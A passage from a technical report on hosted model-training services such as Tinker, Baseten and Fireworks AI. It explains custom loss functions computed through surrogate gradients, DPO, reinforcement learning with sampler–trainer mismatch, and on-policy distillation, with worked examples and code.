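Several other companies and projects have copied Tinker's calls, some so closely that a script needs few changes to move. The package for Loops, Baseten's training service, can replace Tinker's own library without changing even the line `import tinker`. Baseten starts training and sampling servers for each session as the script requests them. The service can still behave differently when the calls are the same. According to Baseten, a run doesn't end when the researcher's program closes. If the run has its own dedicated GPUs, billing continues until someone deactivates it, so a researcher whose script crashes on a Friday evening could be billed for the whole weekend.

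Fireworks AI, which also hosts open models, offers forward-backward passes, optimizer steps and checkpoints through the client described in its *FiretitanServiceClient & TrainingClient*. Customers can train either adapters or all of a model's weights. Preference tuning requires the host to keep the original model available for comparison. If the customer is training an adapter, Fireworks can switch it off to recover the original model, and by default does this on the same GPUs. Training all the weights changes the original model itself, so Fireworks has to run a separate copy.

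Other versions are for people with their own GPUs. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* documents xorl, a training server with clients named after Tinker's. Its example script connects to a server on the user's own machine. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows Tinker's calls going to whatever server address the user supplies. Its example trains a Qwen model to give a new answer when asked its name and who made it, using three passes through 500 examples in batches of eight. SkyRL, OpenTinker and TuFT also let people run this kind of service on their own hardware.

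To offer a model with secret weights through Tinker itself, a laboratory would have to give the weights to Thinking Machines Lab. If it hosted its own server instead, it could keep the weights inside its own network and let outside researchers connect to the server. The researchers could develop and debug an experiment on a public model through Tinker, then run it on the secret model by changing the server address and model name. This resembles the arrangement Casper and colleagues discuss, in which auditors first build their tests on a mock model, except that here the researchers' code would stay on their own computers.

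The laboratory would also decide which calls to answer. It could leave out the export call, limit the rank of adapters, round the logprobs or require human approval for unusual jobs. It would have to examine the software closely before relying on it, because developers who build for open models have little reason to hide the weights from users. For example, a leftover debugging feature that returned activations would be harmless with Qwen but not with a secret model.

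Full-weight training, which xorl allows, needs particular care because the checkpoint is a complete model that differs slightly from the secret one. Anyone who downloaded it would have most of what the laboratory was trying to protect. An adapter checkpoint contains only the small matrices that the researcher trained.

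## How does a custom loss run when the host never sees the code?

Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists seven built-in losses for Tinker, one for supervised learning and six for reinforcement learning. Each works on one Datum at a time, so none can compare two responses to the same prompt.

Tinker's `forward_backward_custom` runs the researcher's loss function on their own computer and exchanges only numbers with the host over the internet. If the researcher sent the loss as Python code instead, the host would have to run a stranger's program on the machines that hold the weights.

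### Splitting the calculation in two

To compute a loss, the model first turns its input into logprobs, and then a formula turns the logprobs into a single number. Only the first part needs the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker divides the work:

1. The host runs a forward pass and returns the logprob of each target token.
2. The client runs the researcher's function on these logprobs to get the loss, L.
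3. The client works out how fast L would change if each logprob moved a little. This gives one derivative, g, for every logprob. PyTorch calculates them automatically.
4. The host runs a forward-backward pass with a simpler loss, the sum of g × logprob, and treats every g as a fixed number.

The simpler loss, or *surrogate*, has exactly the same gradient as the researcher's own loss. This follows from the chain rule. Write θ for any one of the weights in training and l₁, l₂ and so on for the logprobs. A small change in θ moves every logprob, and each logprob moves L, so the effects add up:

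dL/dθ = g₁ × dl₁/dθ + g₂ × dl₂/dθ + …

The surrogate is S = g₁l₁ + g₂l₂ + …, and since the g values are constants, its gradient is

dS/dθ = g₁ × dl₁/dθ + g₂ × dl₂/dθ + …

The two sums are identical. The host never needs the formula for L, only its slope at the current logprobs.

We can check this on the one-weight model by using the square of the logprob as the loss, which is one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples of a custom loss. The model's logprob for "blue" was −1.313, so L = 1.72 and g = 2 × (−1.313) = −2.626. The logprob rises 1.462 times as fast as the weight, so the gradient is −2.626 × 1.462 = −3.84. The host gets the same gradient from the surrogate, −2.626 × logprob, without receiving the code that squares the logprob. The surrogate's value is 3.45 instead of 1.72, but this doesn't affect training because the optimizer uses only the gradient.

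The match holds only for the weights the model had during the first pass. An optimizer step changes the logprobs, so the client then has to run a new forward pass. The researcher can still submit the optimizer step early, as with a built-in loss. According to Thinking Machines Lab, if the researcher's function crashes, the client rejects everything queued behind it, so the run can't continue with missing gradients.

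### A question with four answers

The host can compute the surrogate with ordinary weighted cross-entropy, so it doesn't need a special program. Thinking Machines Lab's *Cross-Entropy* defines that loss as minus the sum of weight × logprob. If the client sets each weight to −g, the two minus signs cancel and leave the sum of g × logprob. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, part of a Tinker client for the Elixir programming language, documents this step.

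Thinking Machines Lab's example is a multiple-choice question about the capital of France. The loss rescales the probabilities of just the four answer letters to add up to one, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct letter's share. Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, with the other 0.15 on the rest of the vocabulary. The four add up to 0.85, so the share of the correct answer, B, is 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.471, and the loss is −ln 0.471 = 0.754.

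For a wrong answer, the derivative of this loss is simply the answer's share. For the correct answer, it is the share minus one.

| Answer | Probability | Logprob | Share of the four | Derivative g | Weight sent to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) London | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.118 | 0.118 | −0.118 |
| B) Paris | 0.40 | −0.916 | 0.471 | −0.529 | 0.529 |
| C) Berlin | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.353 | 0.353 | −0.353 |
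| D) Madrid | 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.059 | 0.059 | −0.059 |

The host receives the last column and runs the backward pass. The next optimizer step then tends to make "B" more likely relative to the other letters, and it pushes hardest against Berlin, the most probable wrong answer. The host computes a loss of −0.387, which has no useful meaning, so the researcher should track the client's loss of 0.754 instead.

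The derivatives add up to zero because this loss depends only on the relative sizes of the four probabilities. If all four were ten times smaller, the shares and the loss would stay the same. This is a weakness, because training this way can teach the model to rank the options but doesn't train it to answer with a letter at all. Ordinary cross-entropy on "B" would start at −ln 0.40 = 0.916 and would also train the model to move probability to "B" from the rest of the vocabulary.

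The host and client exchange little data over the internet. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the host returns 1,000 logprobs and the client sends back 1,000 weights, which is about 4 kilobytes each way at four bytes per number. Any other data the loss uses, such as a target distribution, stays with the researcher. The host can still guess a little from the weights, since the only positive weight in this example marks the correct answer.

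Removing the call alone wouldn't prevent custom losses, because a researcher could do the middle steps by hand on any host that returns logprobs and accepts negative and fractional weights.

### The cost of the extra pass

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a custom loss takes 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary forward-backward pass and up to three times as long. The factor of 1.5 comes from a second forward pass and depends on Tinker training adapters.

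Most of the work in a network is multiplying activations by weight matrices. If the forward pass takes one unit of work, the backward pass takes two more when all the weights are being trained, one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradients of the weights. LoRA freezes the base weights, so the host doesn't compute their gradients. It still has to carry the gradient back through every layer, because the adapters in earlier layers depend on it. The adapters are so small that they add very little work.

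| What is in training | Forward | Backward | Ordinary pass | With a second forward pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| An adapter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The same count explains a figure in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which credits Thinking Machines Lab with showing that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation, or two units in the table instead of three.

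The longer running time is due more to how Tinker schedules forward-backward operations among its users. The exchange with the client also adds some delay, since the host can't begin the second pass until the derivatives arrive. The slowdown is minor when trying out an idea over a few hundred steps, but a nuisance in a long run. Thinking Machines Lab asks users to report custom losses that seem generally useful so it can build them in.

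### Comparing two responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference-tuning method described earlier, needs a loss that joins two sequences. It depends on the margin m, which is how much more the logprob of the preferred response has risen since training began than that of the rejected one. To measure this, the client requests both logprobs before training and stores them as a reference. At each later step, the slope of the loss is:

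d(loss)/dm = −β / (1 + e^(βm))

A response's total logprob is the sum over its tokens, so every token of the preferred response gets this slope as its g, and every token of the rejected response gets the negative of that slope. In the earlier DPO example, where m was 3 and β was 0.1, the client would send a weight of 0.1 / (1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.043 for each preferred token and −0.043 for each rejected one. At the start of training, when m is zero, the weights are ±0.05. If m reached 30, they would shrink to about ±0.005, so pairs the model already separates well have little further effect.

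The client finishes comparing the responses before the host receives these weights, so the host can process the two responses as unrelated examples. `forward_backward_custom` can therefore handle losses that join several sequences, even though the host works on one Datum at a time. The client still needs all the responses it is comparing in the same call.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 202* includes a "DPO-style" loss that leaves out the reference logprobs, and researchers should be careful about copying it. In the earlier example, the preferred response began with a logprob of −20 and the rejected one with −19. Standard DPO starts every pair at a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, but the tutorial's version would start this pair at 0.744. The difference can be much larger when the responses differ in length, because a longer response usually has a lower total logprob. The tutorial's version therefore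 gives extra weight to pairs in which the rejected response was initially more likely.

Baseten's *Loss functions* gives a starting value of about 0.693 for its own DPO loss, which researchers can use to quickly check their own version. Baseten's DPO loss, still in beta, is built into the host, so it needs no second forward pass at each step. The client supplies the reference logprobs and orders the batch in alternating pairs, preferred then rejected.

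Baseten also supports custom losses. The function's extra data can't go in the Datum, so the researcher has to store it in the Python function. Token positions that don't count arrive as zeros, and an average over all positions would mistakenly include them. If a researcher combines a custom loss with a built-in one before an optimizer step, both must sum over tokens, because Baseten rejects a step that mixes sums and averages. This rule would affect the experiment Costa and Vicente proposed, which combines two losses.

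Because the host receives only the derivatives, a loss can look reasonable and still train the wrong thing. Fireworks AI uses the same method, and its documentation includes a reinforcement-learning loss with a penalty meant to keep the model close to a reference model. The penalty is 0.001 × (logprob − reference logprob), summed over the response. Its derivative is 0.001 for every token, before averaging over the batch, whatever the reference logprob is. The penalty therefore pushes down the logprob of every sampled token equally and never pulls the model toward the reference. Squaring the difference would fix this, because the derivative's sign would then depend on which logprob was higher.

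### Which losses don't fit?

A custom loss can be any differentiable function of the logprobs the client requests. A loss that only counts correct answers provides no training signal, because a tiny change in a logprob almost never changes the count, so every g is zero.

A loss over the whole vocabulary works only if the client requests the logprob of every token. Such losses are common in *distillation*, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. The standard distillation loss in EasyDeL, a training library, uses both models' scores for every vocabulary token at every position. For a 1,000-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the host would have to return 150 million logprobs, or 600 megabytes, and the client would have to send back as many weights.

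Tinker lets the client request several target tokens at each position, which makes possible a version that transfers less data. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters is the teacher for one with 30 billion, and training uses only the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position, or 80 kilobytes of logprobs for 1,000 tokens. The client rescales the teacher's 20 probabilities to add up to one and uses them as cross-entropy weights. This doesn't need a custom loss, because the formula is already a weighted sum of logprobs. But it leaves out how the teacher's remaining probability is distributed. A custom loss could recover part of this information by treating all the other tokens as a single 21st outcome, whose probability is one minus the sum of the 20.

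Researchers can't use Tinker to compute losses on *hidden states*, the activations a network passes from layer to layer, because Tinker doesn't return them. MaxText's *Distillation* describes one such loss, which trains a student to match the teacher's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. A safety researcher might also want to train on insecure code while penalizing the "toxic persona" feature that Wang's team found in GPT-4o, but the logprobs don't contain enough information to calculate how active that feature is.

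The surrogate also gets second derivatives wrong. These measure the *curvature* of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. In the one-weight model with the squared logprob, the true curvature is 6.34, but the surrogate's is 2.07. Because the host treats g as fixed, the surrogate includes the way the logprob curves as the weight changes, but not the way the square curves as the logprob changes. A method that needs curvature, or a loss that contains a gradient of its own, therefore can't use this call. In hessian_eigenthings, a tool for measuring curvature, the researcher writes a loss function that takes the model itself as its first argument (*Custom loss functions*), but a Tinker client has no model object to pass in.

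### Moving the loss to the host

Thinking Machines Lab is now testing custom losses that run on the host, which brings back the problem of running untrusted code. It addresses this by accepting only a narrow kind of function. *ServiceClient* documents the feature as an alpha release in version 0.39.0 of the Python library. The researcher passes the function to `create_custom_loss`, gets back a *LossHandle*, and passes that to `forward_backward_custom` in place of the function.

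Before uploading anything, the library traces the loss function with torch.fx, a PyTorch tool that runs a function on placeholder inputs and records the operations. The library rejects any function that uses code other than PyTorch and Python's math module, contains neural-network modules, uses tensors from outside the function, or branches on a tensor's value. A researcher who wants to cap a loss at 5 can't write `if loss > 5`, but `torch.clamp` does the same thing in one operation and should pass.

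By these rules, the four-answer loss could look like this:

```python
def four_answers(logprobs, weights):
    shares = logprobs - torch.logsumexp(logprobs, dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    loss = -(shares * weights).sum()
    return loss, {"custom/four_answers:sum": loss}
```

The second line rescales the four probabilities in logarithmic form. The weights would be 1 for the correct letter at the final position and 0 everywhere else.

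If the host supports the feature, it runs the loss function in a single forward-backward pass, which removes the second forward pass and the wait for the client. Otherwise, the function runs on the client under the same restrictions. The host runs the function once for each Datum and adds up the results, so DPO and other losses that combine several sequences still have to use the slower method. The researcher also gives up some privacy, because the host now receives the loss function and all the data in the Datum.

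A laboratory with secret weights could accept such a function more safely than ordinary Python, because the function works only on logprobs and on data the researcher already has. Twinkle's *Building New Loss* describes the opposite approach, in which users can upload a loss as a Python class to a public hub. The training program downloads the class when needed and passes it the model's standard output object. This is convenient for people who run their own servers, but a laboratory that allowed it for outsiders would have to inspect the code or isolate it from the weights.

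### Returning embeddings instead of logprobs

Fireworks AI offers losses on hidden states for training one kind of model, the *embedding model*. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find related texts by comparing their vectors. Fireworks AI's *Fine tuning your own embeddings model* takes the vector from the final hidden state of the text's last token and scales it to length one. The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors.

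Each training batch contains pairs of a query and a document that should match it. The InfoNCE loss is lower when a query is more similar to its own document than to the others in the batch. Fireworks AI divides the similarities by 0.02 before turning them into probabilities, which magnifies small differences. If two documents have similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 to a query, the first gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)) ≈ 0.92.

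Fireworks AI offers this training in three preview modes. In the `embedding` mode, the host returns the vectors, and the client computes any loss on them and sends back the derivative of that loss with respect to each number in the vectors. This is the same chain-rule method, applied to vectors instead of logprobs. In the `cos_similarity_matrix` mode, the host returns only the similarities, and the client writes its loss in terms of those. In the `contrastive_loss` mode, the host calculates InfoNCE itself and returns a single number.

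The first mode moves far more data. For 64 queries and 64 documents, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, the host returns 524,288 numbers and receives as many derivatives. There are only 4,096 similarities between the queries and the documents. SBERT's *Loss Overview* describes a related technique, GradCache, which computes and stores the derivatives of embeddings in small batches to save GPU memory.

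Fireworks AI tested the `embedding` mode by training a Qwen embedding model for 150 steps to match legal questions with the court opinions a good answer would cite. A standard score of ranking quality rose 39% on questions from cases outside the training set. On a code-search task, where the original model was already strong, the score barely changed.

A host with a secret model would have reason to prefer the `contrastive_loss` mode, since raw hidden states can reveal more about the weights than a single loss does. Even the `embedding` mode returns only one vector per text, from the end of the network, so a researcher couldn't use it to penalize the "toxic persona" at every token of a response.

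## How does reinforcement learning work across hosted sampling and training?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own graded answers, so the host needs two systems, a *sampler* that generates text and a *trainer* that computes gradients. The client receives tokens from the sampler and sends them to the trainer along with their scores.

On Tinker, the loop fits in about a dozen lines:

```python
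for questions in batches:
    sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client().result()
    data = []
    for q in questions:
        group = sampler.sample(q.prompt, 4, settings).result().sequences
        rewards = [grade(s.tokens, q.answer) for s in group]
        mean = sum(rewards) / len(rewards)
        for s, reward in zip(group, rewards):
            data.append(make_datum(q.prompt, s, reward - mean))
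    trainer.forward_backward(data, "importance_sampling")
    trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=4e-5)).result()
```

The researcher writes `grade` and `make_datum`. On each pass, the script publishes the adapter's current weights to a sampler, draws four responses (*rollouts*) to each question, and scores them on the researcher's computer. It then sends the scored rollouts back for training and takes an optimizer step, so the next rollouts come from the updated model. A real script would submit all its sampling requests at once instead of waiting for each group to finish.

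### One prompt, four rollouts

Suppose the one-weight model from the start of this report completes "The sky is" four times, and the grader gives 1 for "blue" and 0 for "green". The answers are blue, green, green and blue, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.5. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus that mean. Comparing answers within a group like this is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method most Tinker examples follow.

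| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Rise in logprob per unit of weight | Push on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1 | +0.5 | 1.462 | 0.731 |
| green | 0 | −0.5 | −0.538 | 0.269 |
| green | 0 | −0.5 | −0.538 | 0.269 |
| blue | 1 | +0.5 | 1.462 | 0.731 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, and the column adds up to 2.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from −0.5 to −0.3, and the probability of "blue" rises from 0.27 to 0.35. The wrong answers helped too, because making "green" less likely makes "blue" more likely.

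Real answers have many tokens, and the script gives every token in a response the same advantage because the grader can't identify which one caused a mistake. Prompt tokens get an advantage of zero. Tinker sums the loss over tokens, so a 1,000-token response counts about ten times as much as a 100-token response with the same advantage. Researchers who don't want this can divide the advantages by the response's length before sending them, as *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) does for losses that sum over tokens.

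If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. This can waste a lot of sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains Llama-3.1-8B on school math, using 16 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. In each of the ten steps it prints, all eight rollouts got the same reward on 50% to 75% of the problems, and the script skipped those problems. The average reward rose only from 0.070 at the first step to 0.078 at the last, so the example shows how the training loop works but doesn't show much learning.

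### What the losses do with a large ratio

So far, the sampler and the trainer have agreed on every probability. In practice they don't quite, so the script also sends the logprob the sampler gave each token when it drew it. The trainer computes its own logprob for the same token and takes the *importance ratio*:

r = p / q = e^(trainer's logprob − sampler's logprob)

Here p is the trainer's probability and q the sampler's. If the sampler gives "blue" a logprob of −1.40 and the trainer gives it −1.31, then r = p/q = e^0.09, or about 1.09. The sampler draws "blue" slightly less often than the trainer would, so each "blue" should count slightly more. Because q × (p/q) = p, weighting tokens by r turns an average over the sampler's distribution into an average over the trainer's.

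Thinking Machines Lab's *Importance Sampling* uses this ratio directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *PPO* (proximal policy optimization) and Thinking Machines Lab's *CISPO* limit it in different ways. With A for the advantage, the loss for one token is:

importance sampling: −r × A

PPO: −min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

CISPO: −clip(r, 0, 4) × A × logprob

The function clip(r, a, b) keeps r between a and b. In CISPO, the trainer treats the clipped ratio as a constant during the backward pass. The limits shown are Tinker's defaults, and researchers can change them.

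The differences are easiest to see in how hard each loss pushes the token's logprob up (positive) or down (negative):

| Ratio | Advantage | Importance sampling | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

With importance sampling, a token with a ratio of 6 gets six times the weight it should have in an ordinary update, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. PPO drops the token if its advantage is positive, because the model has already raised its probability enough, but keeps its full weight if the advantage is negative. CISPO caps the weight in both cases and never drops a token.

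CISPO has no lower limit on the ratio by default, and Thinking Machines Lab warns against adding one when rollouts come from old weights. If a token's ratio has fallen to 0.3, the model is already much less likely to produce that token than the sampler was. A lower limit of 0.8 would give the token more than twice the weight it should have. This could move the trainer further from the sampler, push more tokens past the limit and increase the error.

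None of these losses penalizes the model for drifting from where it started. Researchers can subtract such a penalty from the reward, which Thinking Machines Lab says is the mathematically correct place for it. This also avoids the mistake described in the previous section, where Fireworks AI's penalty pushed every sampled token down equally. Subtracting the difference between a token's logprob and its reference logprob lowers the advantage of tokens that have become more likely and raises it for those that have become less likely, which pulls the model back toward its starting point.

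### Why the sampler and trainer disagree

A sampler and a trainer that load identical weights can still compute different probabilities. Engineers optimize the sampler for generating text quickly and the trainer for computing gradients, so the two add the same numbers in different orders. The order can change the result because computers round after each addition. For example, if a computer keeps four digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001.

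The differences are usually tiny, but occasionally they change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampler produced "that", while the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break.

To test whether this matters, the researchers built VeXact, a sampler whose logprobs match the trainer's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on math twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used sampler. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, but then its reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.534. Only the sampler differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding alone can ruin a run.

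The importance ratio doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a second experiment, with PPO-style clipping on a smaller Qwen model, the team computed the ratio from the sampler's own logprobs, as Tinker's losses do. Training reward still dropped to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 for VeXact. The ratio changes how much each token counts, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model, so an improvement there may not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of token logprobs moved in the opposite direction from their advantage. Some combinations of existing corrections did come close to VeXact, though.

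*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another limit of per-token ratios, which correct the choice of the next token given the text so far but not how often the sampler produces that text.

Only the host can remove the mismatch at its source, by making its sampler and trainer calculate in the same way. The client can still measure it, because `forward_backward` returns the trainer's logprobs and the script already has the sampler's. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitoring the *KL divergence*, here the average gap between the two sets of logprobs, and says that in its experience training is stable when this stays below 0.01 (*RL Hyperparameters*).

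### Rollouts that finish on old weights

With a fixed *snapshot*, every rollout in a batch comes from the same weights, and the trainer has to wait for the slowest one. If 127 rollouts finish in a minute and one takes ten, the trainer is idle for nine minutes. In *asynchronous* training, the trainer instead updates the model while the sampler is still working, so some rollouts come from weights that are several steps old.

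Asynchronous training can save a lot of time. According to AReaL's *Asynchronous RL*, the guide to an open-source training system, it is typically twice as fast as synchronous training. nano-verl's *One Step Off Policy Async Trainer* reports a comparison in which letting generation run one step ahead of training cut a run from 18 hours 21 minutes to 13 hours 6 minutes. The faster run finished higher on one accuracy measure (0.657 against 0.605) and lower on the other (0.404 against 0.422), so the one-step delay did no obvious harm. Prime Intellect's training software, which can spread a run across distant machines, allows a two-step delay by default to leave time for sending new weights over the internet.

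Long delays are much more damaging. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small Qwen model for 40 steps on an arithmetic game under two kinds of mismatch. One sampler stored the current weights at low precision, while the other calculated normally but kept the initial weights throughout. With an up-to-date, full-precision sampler, the model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%.

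| Correction | Accuracy, low-precision sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

*Score centering* removes a bias that appears when the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's. Suppose the one-weight trainer gives "blue" a probability of 0.27 and the sampler gives it 0.30. If both answers have the same advantage, there is nothing to learn, so the average push should be zero. But the sampler picks "blue" too often, which makes the average push (0.30 − 0.27) × 2 = 0.06 times the advantage. Score centering subtracts this average. It completely repaired the low-precision run, where the sampler's error stayed nearly constant. With a stale sampler, each update widened the gap between the sampler and the trainer, and neither correction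 came close to repairing the run.

Forty steps is far more delay than Thinking Machines Lab recommends. The lab advises discarding rollouts more than a few steps old, starting with a limit below five. Instead of a fixed limit, Li and colleagues suggest tracking the *effective sample size*, which falls when a few large ratios outweigh the rest. Ten tokens that each have a ratio of 1 have an effective size of 100%, but if one ratio rises to 10, it falls to (19²) / (10 × 109), or 33%. In one of their runs with a larger model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, the same step at which the effective size dropped below half. Their method fetches new weights for the sampler at that point. A Tinker client could do the same, since it has the logprobs needed for the calculation.

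Researchers disagree about whether the rounding error stays constant in longer runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch grows as training goes on and is tied to noise in the gradients. It proposes lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer, which it treats as an early warning of collapse. Li and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show this growth. The remedy suits a service like Tinker, where the script sends a learning rate with every optimizer step.

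Some hosts now offer losses designed to handle mismatch between sampling and training. Baseten has one based on score centering, and Tinker has an early version of one called `stable_reinforce`. To use either, the researcher turns on an option that makes the sampler record extra information about its probabilities. Tinker keeps these records on the host, and the client refers to them by ID when it requests training.

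### Updating the sampler in mid-flight

Tinker at first only supported sampling from fixed snapshots of the weights. It now also has *in-flight* sampling clients, which can pick up newer weights during a rollout. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a script publishes weights W1, starts some rollouts, trains further and publishes W2. New rollouts get a client that guarantees W2 or newer. The old rollouts continue and can switch to W2 once it reaches their machine, so the start of an answer may come from W1 and the rest from W2. AReaL also allows a single rollout to span several versions of the weights.

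The importance ratio still works for such a mixture because the sampler records each token's logprob when it draws the token, but no single version of the model wrote the whole answer. The old client also keeps its cached intermediate results for the text so far, so W2 may continue from numbers that W1 computed. Snapshots are easier to interpret, and Zhu and You chose them for OpenTinker, which ties each group of rollouts to a numbered version and refreshes the sampler only at set points. In-flight updates keep the rollouts closer to the current model during a long task with many tool calls, but in a controlled experiment it is usually more important to know exactly which weights produced each answer.

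The sampler and trainer can be separate resources, and they can belong to different companies. Fireworks AI's dedicated service bills them separately, and the researcher has to refresh the sampler's weights before collecting new rollouts. Sail Research documents a loop in which Tinker trains the adapter and Sail's machines generate all the rollouts. Sail can do this because it also has the base model. If the base model were secret, both systems would have to stay inside the same protected network.

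The internet connection between client and host adds little delay. In the school-math example, a step has 128 rollouts of at most 256 tokens, or up to about 260 kilobytes at four bytes for each token and four for its logprob. Tinker returns a whole response at once, so the client waits for the network once per turn instead of once per token. An agent that makes 50 tool calls with a network delay of 0.1 seconds each loses five seconds in total, and other rollouts can run while it waits.

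### Mantic's forecasting model

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, used this loop to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to predict world events. Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of Mantic describe the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in March 2026. They trained the model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Research agents first gathered information on each question, and the model then read it, reasoned and gave a probability. Training used groups of eight and a batch size of 64, so one pass through the questions would take about 156 steps. They also corrected for the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Mantic didn't publish the cost.

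The reward came from the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The reward is 1 − (forecast − outcome)², which is highest on average when the model reports its actual estimate of the probability. It also wastes fewer groups than right-or-wrong grading, which can give different forecasts the same reward. If an event happens and four forecasts gave it 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, so each forecast gets a different advantage.

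Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of such questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would score 22.3. Training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models Mantic compared it with, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The result shows how much training can add to an open model, but the comparison models are now more than a generation old, so it doesn't show how the trained model would rank today.

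The trained model also made different mistakes from the other models, so it was useful in combination with them. Mantic's best mix of five forecasts had two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only Grok 4 was harder to replace than the trained model. Mantic seems to have chosen the mix on the same questions it used for scoring, so the best proportions may differ on new questions.

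Thinking Machines Lab later published *Forecasting with RL*, a smaller forecasting recipe that other researchers can rerun. It trains models on events that closed before October 20, 2025, and tests them on events first seen on or after that date. Training runs for 128 steps, with 16 questions per step and 32 forecasts per question, for a total of 65,536 forecasts. The average Brier reward rose from 0.795 to 0.848 for GLM-5.3 and from 0.800 to 0.829 for Qwen3.8-27B. Always answering 50% would earn 0.750, and always answering the average rate in the training set would earn 0.771. Qwen's score rose to 0.826 by step 64 but was down to 0.807 at step 96, so a researcher who ended the run there and tested only the final checkpoint could have reached a quite different conclusion.

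### Distillation with a grade for every token

A right-or-wrong reward gives one number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. In *on-policy distillation*, a stronger teacher model grades every token the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) needs only a small change to the loop. The student generates rollouts as before. The client then sends them to the teacher through `compute_logprobs`, which returns the logprob the teacher would have given each token, and sets:

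advantage = teacher's logprob − student's logprob

If the student gave a token a log-probability of −0.5 and the teacher gives it −3.0, the advantage is −2.5, and training makes the token less likely. The teacher scores each finished response in a single forward pass, which is much cheaper than generating a response.

In one example, a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the final wrong answer, which followed predictably from what came before. An ordinary grader would have penalized all these tokens equally.

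The main experiment started with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems, after supervised training on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with 77,000 prompts and four rollouts per prompt, raised the score to 70%.

| Method | AIME'24 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ operations for the student, 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher |
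| Reinforcement learning, by the Qwen team | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| On-policy distillation, by the Qwen team | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |
| On-policy distillation, by Thinking Machines Lab | 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for the student, 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher |

Thinking Machines Lab calculates that distillation used 9 times less compute than supervised training if the teacher's answers already exist, and about 30 times less if they have to be generated. Both figures compare a real run with an extrapolated one, and neither includes the supervised training that came before distillation. The distillation run also started from a checkpoint made by full fine-tuning, which Tinker doesn't offer, and a rank-32 adapter ended up 6% behind. The Qwen team's tenfold saving over reinforcement learning is better evidence, because the team measured both methods.

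In a direct comparison, the company trained a model on math with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps. Reinforcement learning was still needed to find the strategy that the copy learned, but the result suggests that most of the compute goes into that search. A student trained on 5,120 rollouts of a single math problem also came close to its teacher's performance.

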